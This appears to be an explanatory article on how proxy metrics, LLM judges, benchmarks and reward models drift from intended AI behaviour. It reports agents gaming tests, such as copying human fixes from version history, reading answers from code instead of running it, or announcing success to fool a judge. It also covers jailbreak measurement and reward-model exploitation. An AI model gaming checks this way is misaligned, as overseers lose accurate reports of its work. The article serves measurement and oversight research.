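# How proxy metrics for intended behaviour fail in deployed AI systems, and how monitoring can catch it

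## What is a proxy for intended behaviour, and why do deployed systems depend on one?

Organisations that deploy an AI system need to know whether it does what they want. A shop that uses a language model to answer customers wants each customer's problem solved correctly and within the shop's rules, but no instrument measures that directly. The shop can instead measure whether a reply contains a forbidden phrase, whether a refund appears in the payments database, how many stars a customer clicked, or whether the customer wrote again. These measurements are proxies, and operators rely largely on them to judge a deployed system. When a proxy no longer reflects what the operator wants, its values may still look good for months.

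The *intent* (or *target*) is what the people responsible for a system want it to do, whether or not anyone can measure it directly. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity they use in its place. The simplest proxies are *heuristic checks*, which are pass-or-fail rules such as a keyword filter or a unit test (a short program that runs code and compares the result with the expected one). Another kind of proxy is a *judge*, a language model that scores another system's outputs, usually against written criteria. Any proxy that sorts outputs into passes and fails can make two kinds of error. A *false pass* is a bad output that the proxy accepts, and a *false fail* is a good output that it rejects.

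Both errors occur in practice. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a benchmark on which the model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. One fault was a false fail, in which the grader expected 96.124991… and rejected the answer 96.12. The score rose to 95% after repairs to the test and a switch to a less restrictive software harness around the model. A false pass occurs when, for example, a booking agent writes that a flight is booked although the airline's database holds no reservation, and a check that reads only the conversation accepts the result.

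### The proxies around one assistant

Suppose a retailer runs a support assistant that answers questions about orders, tracks parcels and issues refunds. The retailer evaluates the assistant with commonly used measures.

Before release, developers put the assistant through test conversations, often with a second language model playing the customer. In Anthropic's example of a refund request, code checks whether the ticket is closed and the refund processed, and whether the assistant verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to $100 or less. A judge scores whether the assistant showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and followed the policy it had looked up. The test results are a proxy for how the assistant will treat real customers, and they cover only the situations that somebody thought to write down.

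Such tests can be good proxies. At Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, a new version of a support agent goes live only if judges score it no worse than the current one on real or simulated conversations. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that these scores correlated strongly with results among the bank's customers. Many teams have no comparable test. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews with 20 teams that had agents in production or pilot use, 15 of which had no curated set of tasks with expected answers. Those teams relied on live comparisons between versions, user feedback and production monitoring.

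Once the assistant is live, heuristic checks can run on every reply before the customer sees it. They are fast, take little compute, and always give the same result for the same reply. The retailer might block any reply that contains the word "guarantee", as a proxy for the rule that the assistant must not promise what the shop cannot deliver. That filter would block a harmless sentence about the manufacturer's two-year guarantee but let through the promise "you will definitely have it by Friday".

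A judge can handle that difference because it reads the conversation for meaning. It stands in for an expert reviewer, and companies already bill customers based on its verdicts. Zendesk, which sells customer-support software, has a language model read each ticket conversation to verify that the assistant resolved the request, and charges only for those that pass. How well the judge replaces a reviewer depends heavily on what it can see. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested 25 configurations of AI agents on simulated retail and airline support tasks whose true outcomes could be checked, mostly from the state of a database. Overall, 40.2% of the conversations failed the customer's task. Among the conversations accepted by a judge that saw the agent's actions, the customer's goal and the full transcript, 20.0% had failed. Among those accepted by a second judge, which saw only what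 a customer would see, 32.7% had failed, and this judge's scores separated successes from failures no better than chance.

User ratings stand in for the customer's verdict on the service, but few customers give a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks in about 2% of some 6,300 conversations with a coding assistant. At that rate, the retailer would hear from 20 customers in every 1,000. Those 20 would not be a fair sample either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that people who give feedback on the assistant Claude are a self-selected group whose conversations may differ from typical use.

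A larger sample would not fix the other weakness of ratings, which is that a pleasant conversation can end in failure. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 of the simulated conversations without knowing the outcomes. Of the conversations the panel found satisfying, 57.5% had failed the task, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating did not predict success. The raters only read transcripts and never had to wait for a refund, but real customers who fill in a survey at the end of a chat don't yet know whether their refund will arrive either.

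Business measures have the advantage of covering every conversation. They stand in for problems solved and staff time saved, and they often count a customer's silence as success. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution for its support agent Fin, and counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. A customer who leaves in frustration counts too, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the charge. Zendesk counts a resolution after 72 hours of inactivity in a chat, provided that an AI evaluation also finds the reply relevant, though a relevant reply can still be wrong.

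Business measures also depend on which cases the assistant handles itself. Nubank tracks a self-service rate (the share of requests settled without a human agent) alongside a satisfaction score from a survey sent right after the conversation. Gupta and colleagues point out that a team can usually raise satisfaction by passing hard cases and angry customers to staff, which lowers the self-service rate and doesn't improve the assistant.

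Human review comes closest to measuring intended behaviour, and it is still the most common method. Pan and colleagues asked practitioners how they evaluate deployed agents. Of the 31 who answered, 74% named human review, 52% a judging model and 42% rules, and many named more than one. Every interviewed team that used a judging model also used human review. Some had experts review the cases where the model had low confidence, along with a random sample of those where it was confident.

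### Why operators do not measure the intent itself

Having people check whether every ticket was solved would take the retailer 83 hours per 1,000 tickets, at five minutes each, and remove much of the saving that justified the assistant. For many tasks, the outcome is also known too late to guide corrections. The developers of an insurance agent told Pan and colleagues that they learn of its mistakes through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. Software is a rare exception because developers can find out within minutes whether code compiles and passes its tests. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites research that describes correct labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Participants in the institute's workshops added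 that it is often unclear what to monitor.

The last complaint is about more than budget, because experts who read the same answer disagree about whether it is right. In the customer-support data behind *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), only one annotator had flagged the error in 26–30% of the answers with an error label. The annotators also worked from live customer records, while the judge saw only the evidence available to the assistant, so the two could disagree without either being careless. The researchers rechecked 124 answers that both had marked as faulty and in which the judge had reported only breaches of the response requirements. The annotators had identified the same problem in 32 of these, but in 69 their flag was based on a currency artefact of the interface.

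Sometimes it is unclear whose wishes count. Anthropic describes a simulated booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy. The test recorded a failure, though Anthropic considers the result a better solution for the user. An airline might well call it a failure too. Until the people responsible decide such cases, the intended behaviour isn't settled, so no proxy can match it, and human labels have the same problem. Human labels are still the best measure available, so operators reserve them for small samples that show how far to trust the cheaper measures.

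### A score that is right by coincidence

Suppose the retailer's assistant handles 1,000 tickets and solves 800 of them. Nobody at the retailer knows this figure. The retailer instead has a judge that passes 95% of the solved tickets and 20% of the unsolved ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 760 | 40 (false fails) | 800 |
| Unsolved | 40 (false passes) | 160 | 200 |
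| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The judge passes 760 + 40 = 800 tickets, or 80%, which matches the true rate. But it misjudges 80 tickets. The rate is correct only because the 40 bad outcomes it passes offset the 40 good ones it rejects.

To see how fragile this is, write θ for the true share of solved tickets, *s* for the share of solved tickets that the judge passes, and *f* for the share of unsolved tickets that it passes. Then

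pass rate = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ) = 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80.

The errors cancel when false passes equal false fails, that is, when *f*(1 − θ) = (1 − *s*)θ. Solving for θ gives *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*), which here is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge has only one such crossover. The pass rate overstates the true rate below that point and understates it above. For example, if the assistant solved 700 tickets, the same judge would report 725.

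The agreement is therefore specific to this system, this judge and this traffic. If the assistant gets better or worse, θ changes, and if the judge is replaced or given new instructions, *s* and *f* change. A new mix of tickets can change all three, since a judge that is reliable on lost parcels may be poor at disputed refunds. The retailer sees only the pass rate, and many combinations of θ, *s* and *f* produce 80%.

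A judge's false-pass rate is easy to confuse with the share of its accepted tickets that are unsolved. In the example, the judge accepts 40 of the 200 unsolved tickets, so its false-pass rate is 20%, but those 40 are only 5% of the 800 tickets it accepts. Bodhwani and colleagues report a "false-accept rate" of 20.0% for their better-informed judge, but that figure is a share of accepted conversations, so it can't be compared with the example's 20%.

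Overall accuracy also misleads because, when a system is usually right, a judge can look accurate while catching few or no failures. The retailer's judge agrees with the truth on 920 of 1,000 tickets, but a judge that passes everything would agree on 800 and catch no failures. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) therefore singles out the gap between *s* and *f*, which is 0.75 for the retailer's judge and zero for the judge that passes everything.

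### Four ways a working proxy fails later

Some proxies are poor measures of the intended behaviour from the start, while others start out accurate, as the retailer's judge does, and become inaccurate later.

- **Gaming:** something that selects for the proxy (training, an agent, a person) raises it without serving the intent, as when developers keep whichever prompt wins the most passes and end up with an assistant that announces success in every reply.
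- **Version drift:** a change to the model, the prompt, the surrounding software or the judge breaks what the proxy means, so that 80% before an update and 80% after it are different findings.
- **Distribution shift:** the inputs change, or the right answers to them do, as when January fills the queue with returned gifts.
- **Decay:** the yardstick itself gradually loses information, because nearly every system now passes the test, because its questions have leaked into training data, or because its reference answers are out of date.

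Other writers use "drift" and "decay" more loosely. Rao and colleagues, who call the field's common terminology nascent, use "drift" for changes in incoming data and quote a workshop participant who spoke of "interpretive drift" in how people use a system. Anthropic also uses "drift" for test suites that no longer match a changing product. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses "metric decay" for tests that lose their value because developers optimise models to pass them, which is gaming under the definitions above. The essay also applies the term to leaked test questions, which do count as decay under those definitions.

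Distribution shift changes what is being measured, while decay makes the measure itself less reliable. One event can cause both. If the retailer cuts its returns window from 60 days to 30, the right answer to a customer's question changes, which is shift. The stored test answers that still give 60 days are now out of date, which is decay, and an assistant that states the new policy correctly will fail the test.

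## When is a metric wrong from the first day?

Unlike a proxy damaged by gaming, version drift, distribution shift or decay, a metric that is wrong from the first day has always measured something other than what was intended. Psychologists faced this problem early because they cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic account of it. A measure has *construct validity* to the extent that it captures the thing it is named after. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high still measures temperature, so its error is not a failure of construct validity. A "resolution rate" that counts customers who stopped writing does fail in this way, because customers can stop writing without having their problems resolved.

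The psychologist Samuel Messick separated two faults in his 1989 chapter *Validity*. A proxy may leave out part of the intent, or it may count something irrelevant. If the retailer checks only that a refund appears in the payments database, it leaves out whether the customer was entitled to one. If it relies on star ratings, it also counts the courier's lateness, which the assistant did not cause. An omission needs a second measure, while an irrelevant influence has to be removed or held constant. Collecting more of the same data fixes neither fault, because a bigger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

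### Health costs as a measure of health need

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that many American hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for care-management programmes, which give extra attention to people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs, on the reasoning that sick people cost more. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Science, 2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues compared its scores with how ill patients were, measured by their number of active chronic conditions. They used the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital.

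The algorithm predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups, but at the same score, Black patients were sicker. Above the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically marked patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. The fault lay in the *label*, the quantity that the algorithm had learned to predict. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Cost therefore excluded untreated needs, and better access to care made patients appear sicker.

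Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cutoff. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. They also trained versions of the algorithm that differed only in the label. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. An index that combined predicted health with predicted cost removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients who had the same score. Health-based labels still understate the needs of patients who rarely see a doctor, because those patients receive few diagnoses, but they do so less than cost does.

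Within days of the Science study's publication, New York's health and insurance regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule on decision tools in patient care. The rule included a general ban on discrimination. It also required providers that take federal money to look for tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The algorithm in the study did not use race as an input, so such a search could miss it.

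### Passing the tests and being merged

A software metric can also be wrong from the first day, even though tests return results within minutes. Many coding benchmarks give a model a problem that an old *pull request* (a proposed change to a project's code) solved, then run the project's tests on the model's solution. But a company that uses a coding agent wants changes that the project's maintainers would also merge (accept into the main code).

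METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of this type. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as the maximum and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

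After this correction, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Without the correction, the gap was 35 points. The tests erred mostly by passing changes they should have failed. When maintainers reviewed a small set of changes that had failed, they found a wrongly rejected one for only 1 of 27 problems.

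Some rejections were for code quality, which the tests didn't measure. Others were for changes that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, so the tests didn't fully measure correctness either. In METR's study, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the models, but the models couldn't revise their work after criticism as a human contributor would, which put them at a disadvantage. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

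Borrowed tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request were written to check one particular change, so they may reject a different but valid solution. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to deal with both errors. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, and each task took more than 40 hours. Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and any other solution earns a weighted share of all the criteria.

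Each author looked for false passes by trying to get a bad solution through the tests, as a lazy or hostile programmer might. The author looked for false fails by writing a valid solution unlike the reference one and checking whether it passed. If a test would reject good code because of a function's name, a language model adapts the test to the code. The graders also run the agent's own tests on the original, broken program, where those tests should fail.

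One task is to write a new function that prints every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The output is the same either way, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass this code. A blocking criterion rejects it because a later change to the function could separate the first line from the rest. Another maintainer might have accepted the code. FrontierCode fixes each maintainer's judgement in advance, so its grading avoids the noise that METR found between reviews but still reflects the maintainer's taste.

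Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the current version, which adds larger tasks and more criteria for what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a thorough agent fixes both. Even the changes that the projects had merged were an unreliable guide to the right answer. The reference solution differs from the merged change in 80% of the tasks, and in one case an audit found a security hole in the merged code.

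Claude Opus 5.5 led FrontierCode at its launch in October 2026 with 45.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November, the best result in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The share of changes fit to merge, by the benchmark's own standard, is at least as high as the score, because a change that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points for style. FrontierCode remains a proxy, since tests and judging models apply the maintainers' criteria and no maintainer reads each result.

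### Flaws inside the tasks

A benchmark can have a sensible scoring rule and still contain broken tasks. The evidence is often in the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, but these are too long for people to read in bulk. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to scan them for four flaws. Two of these let an agent pass without the skill being tested, because the answer is in the task's files or is easy to guess. The other two make a capable agent fail, because its tools are broken or the task doesn't state the answer's format.

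CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, had all four problems to some degree. In one task, the agent was supposed to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting plot, but it read the labels in the plotting code and never ran the programs. In another, the answer was the colour of a line, and the grader accepted "blue" but rejected "light blue". In SWE-bench Verified, some agents found the human-written fix in the project's version history and copied it.

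The scanners were better at detecting some flaws than others. With GPT-5.4 as the scanner, they caught 93% of the transcripts in which human graders saw a guessable task, and 70% of those in which the answer was exposed. The published accuracy figures imply that only about four in ten flags for exposed answers were right, and about one in six for broken tools. The rate for broken tools was low partly because the scanner had no information about which obstacles the benchmark's designers had intended. The graders could see the scanner's verdict while they worked, which may have biased their labels towards it. A scanner also can't find a fault that leaves no trace in the transcript, such as an error in the scoring code.

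Finding no flaws is therefore strong evidence only if enough transcripts were checked. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's transcripts show a flaw and a scanner catches half of them. Each transcript then has a 2.5% chance of being correctly flagged, and the chance of seeing no correct flags in 120 transcripts is 0.975¹²⁰, or about 5%. This is why Mohl and colleagues ask for about 120 scanned transcripts with no flaw found before ruling out a rate that high, or about 75 if the transcripts are read by people who catch 80% of flaws.

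### Counting refusals by their wording

Researchers who study *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model past its safety training, need to count how often a model gives a harmful answer. Many early studies searched each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counted every reply without one as harmful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Alexandra Souly, Qingyuan Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that such shortcuts can miscount badly. A phrase search counts gibberish as a successful attack because it contains no apology, and it counts a reply that apologises and then gives working instructions as a refusal.

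Souly and colleagues replaced the phrase list with a judge that first checks whether the model refused. If it did not, the judge rates how specific and convincing the answer is. The judge's scores agreed with human ratings far better than the phrase list did, and many published jailbreaks turned out weaker than reported. One reason is that attacks that got past a model's refusals also tended to make its answers worse.

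A retailer could easily make the same mistake in the other direction by counting refusals with a search for "I'm sorry". The count would include every reply that begins "I'm sorry your parcel is late" and goes on to solve the problem.

### When a crude metric still ranks systems correctly

People who use crude metrics often reply that they don't need the true rate, only to know which of two systems is better, and that a biased measure can tell them that. METR partly agrees, and says its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

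The formula for the retailer's judge shows when the reply holds. With θ as the share of tickets solved, and *s* and *f* as the judge's pass rates on solved and unsolved tickets, it rearranges to

pass rate = *f* + (*s* − *f*)θ.

If two assistants have the same *s* and *f*, and *s* is larger than *f*, the one that solves more tickets also gets the higher pass rate, apart from sampling noise. The retailer's judge counts 800 tickets as solved when 800 are, and 725 when 700 are, so it shrinks the difference from 100 to 75 but gets the order right.

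Suppose the weaker assistant ends every reply by confidently announcing success, and the judge therefore passes half of its unsolved tickets instead of a fifth. It then gets 0.95 × 700 + 0.50 × 300 = 815 passes, more than the stronger assistant. A crude metric ranks systems reliably only if its error rates are about the same for each of them, and a difference in style is enough to make those rates differ.

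The metrics in the cases above can also get rankings wrong. Cost ranked patients of the same race roughly correctly, since higher scores went with more illness in both groups, but it misranked Black patients relative to White ones. Phrase matching can score a jailbreak that produces nonsense above one that produces usable instructions. In METR's study, GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, so the tests overstated some models' performance more than others'.

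The two latest versions of FrontierCode give a rough idea of how much a ranking can change when a benchmark becomes stricter and broader. Cognition ran eight models, each at its best setting, on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.1 (rank) | Version 2.0 (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% (1st) | 45.5% (1st) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% (2nd) | 42.8% (2nd) |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% (3rd) | 23.9% (6th) |
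| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% (4th) | 28.6% (3rd) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% (5th) | 26.3% (4th) |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% (6th) | 24.3% (5th) |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% (7th) | 17.7% (8th) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% (8th) | 19.3% (7th) |

Of the 28 pairs of models, 24 keep their order. All four reversals are between models that were at most three points apart on the older, narrower version, and three of them involve SWE-2, which drops from third place to sixth. Larger leads held in this comparison, but a small lead on the older version was weak evidence that a model would also lead on the newer one.

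A correct ranking also doesn't show that the best system is good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research institute Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that top the institute's own index of AI capabilities, met its standard for employees.

### Repairing a metric before launch

The most direct remedy is to change the label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with data the hospital already held. For refund tickets, the retailer could count refunds that reached the customer's account in the amount its policy allows, instead of counting customers who fall silent. It would have to wait a few days for each result and would still need another measure for questions that involve no payment.

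If no better label exists, the operator can compare the proxy with expert judgement before relying on it. The retailer might run a pilot and have experienced staff check 200 tickets, which would take about 17 hours at five minutes per ticket. If a fifth of the tickets are unsolved, the sample will contain about 40 unsolved tickets. If the judge passes 8 of those 40, the estimated false-pass rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 35%. A sample of this size is therefore large enough to identify a useless judge but too small to choose between two decent ones.

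The retailer should also break the results down by type of ticket and customer, because the cost algorithm looked sound until somebody compared patients by race. Two people should check some of the same tickets, since METR's maintainers turned down a third of the changes that their own projects had merged. The exercise that Lu and colleagues gave their task authors takes even less work. Someone on the team writes a bad reply that they expect to pass the check and a good one that they expect to fail, then runs the check on both.

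Some gaps will remain, and the operator should list them next to the number. The retailer could rename its resolution rate "no further message within 72 hours" and note that the figure doesn't measure whether the answer was correct or the refund arrived, and that it includes customers who gave up.

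## How does optimising a metric turn it against its purpose?

A flaw in a metric may do little harm while people only read the number. It matters much more once they use it to choose between systems or to train one, because selection and training favour whatever the metric overrates. The retailer's judge, for example, passes too many replies that announce success. If the developers try many prompts and keep the one with the most passes, they may well adopt a prompt that produces such replies, even if it solves fewer tickets.

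The economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". *Goodhart's law* is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which often operate together.

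| Variant | How the metric and the goal separate | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors in the score | The best-scoring prompt out of 1,000 owes part of its score to tickets that the judge misjudged in its favour |
| Extremal | The highest scores lie outside the range in which the metric tracked the goal | Longer answers were better in the training data, so a model trained to score well writes far too much |
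| Causal | Somebody raises the metric by a route that bypasses the goal | Customers whose problem is solved often say thank you, so developers make the assistant ask for thanks |
| Adversarial | People or agents with other goals respond to the metric | A vendor that knows a shop's test questions tunes its model to those questions |

### Why the winner disappoints

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four and the hardest to avoid, according to Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), because it appears whenever the metric and the goal are not identical. Its size is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let *T* be the true quality of a candidate, *E* the error in its score, and *M* = *T* + *E* the score itself. Assume that *T* and *E* are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and define

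*b* = var(*T*) / (var(*T*) + var(*E*)).

Now consider the remainder *T* − *bM*. Its covariance with *M* is var(*T*) − *b*(var(*T*) + var(*E*)), which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score is. It follows that

expected *T* given *M* = *m* is *m* × var(*T*) / (var(*T*) + var(*E*)).

Suppose the retailer's developers generate 1,000 prompts and keep the one with the highest score, and that quality and error both have a variance of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, about 4.6. The winner's expected true quality is half of that, about 2.3, and the other half is error.

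The chosen prompt's quality, 2.3 standard deviations above average, still beats about 99% of the candidates, although the best prompt in the pool would have an average true quality of 3.24. Searching more prompts would also help, since the winner among a million would score about 6.9 and have a true quality of about 3.4. If regressional Goodhart is the only problem, the candidate with the highest score is still the best choice, but its score overstates its quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule to correct the estimate. Here that means halving the winning score, though in practice the developers would need some trusted human labels to estimate how large the errors are.

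### Errors with heavy tails

That reassuring result depends on the errors being normally distributed and unrelated to quality. Some distributions have a *heavy tail*, meaning the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A judge would have heavy-tailed errors if a few odd strings of text could raise its score enormously. The highest score among many candidates would then almost certainly come from one huge error and be nearly useless as a measure of quality.

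*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves versions of both outcomes, assuming that the error is independent of quality. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of candidates above a threshold falls back to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thin enough and quality has no upper bound, expected quality rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also traces the outcome to the tail of the error. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

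Heavy tails also defeat a common safeguard. Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, which learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer, then scores the language model's answers during training. To keep the language model from exploiting errors in the score, developers penalise its *KL divergence*, a measure of how far its output distribution has moved from the original. But the language model can raise its average score by 10 points, for example, by producing outputs that score 1,000 one time in 100, or outputs that score 1,000,000 one time in 100,000.

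Raising the probability of a rare output from *q* to *a* adds roughly *a* × ln(*a*/*q*) to the divergence. Suppose the original model exceeds a score of *x* with probability 1/*x*³, a heavy tail. The first strategy then adds about 0.16 and the second about 0.0003, so the more extreme exploit incurs almost no penalty. If the probability is instead e^(−*x*), a light tail, both strategies add about 10. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that, with a heavy-tailed reward, a model can reach any average score at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

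Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails, not heavy ones. They also searched for token sequences that would trick the larger model. Using the most effective sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026, at a divergence of about 13. A stronger search might find sequences that raise the score more, and larger or newer reward models could behave differently.

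Even when errors are light-tailed, selecting for high scores may not improve quality, because the errors may depend on quality. Imagine a judge that scores excellent and terrible replies exactly but makes large, unbiased errors on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go to mediocre replies that it happened to overrate. Kwa and colleagues give a mathematical version of this example, in which selecting ever more strictly leaves expected quality at the average.

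### How far developers can push a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score, the *gold score*, as the truth. They used this model's labels for pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

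They used two methods of optimisation. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and the original model's gold score set to zero, the results fitted these curves:

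best-of-n: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The coefficient α determines the early gains, and β determines how fast they shrink. Setting the slope to zero gives the distance at which the gold score peaks. With best-of-n, the peak is at *d* = α/2β, and the score returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the score returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress.

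For best-of-n, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for predicting the best-of-n gold score from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the score when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models were more robust to optimisation. Proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

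Regressional Goodhart alone cannot explain the fall, because expected quality always rises with the score in the calculation above. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. As training continues, the answers become less like those the reward model learned from, and its errors on them are no longer harmless noise. Kwa and colleagues offer the compatible explanation that the answers a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad.

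Some methods train the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

More recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified model in which a system picks one answer from many whose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If *K* is the permitted divergence, *M* the number of comparisons in the training data and *p* the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

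σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once the divergence exceeds roughly the logarithm of the amount of data, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises the limit very slowly. If the gain grows with √(log *M*), doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons support would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion, comparisons.

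Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth and from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The √(log *M*) curve explained 95–99% of the variation in peak gains. For the smallest proxy model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the experiments are stronger evidence for very slow growth than for the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted finished answers and did not train a language model against the proxy.

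All three experiments used a language model's judgements as the ground truth. They therefore show how a proxy diverges from a better proxy, but they don't measure any gap between that better proxy and what people want.

### When maximising a proxy does harm

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues called a proxy *unhackable* if raising it can never lower the true reward. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary of that work, a proxy meets this standard, trivial cases aside, only if it ranks every possible way of behaving in the same order as the true reward does. Pass rates and star ratings fall far short of this, as does every other practical proxy, so all of them leave room for gaming. The damage depends on whether optimisation reaches behaviours that the proxy and the true reward rank differently.

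Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when optimising a metric turns it against its purpose. The argument uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the value of a situation depends on several features, the proxy counts only some of them, and all of them compete for limited resources. Fully maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, lowering it would free resources to raise a counted one, so the proxy could not yet be at its maximum.

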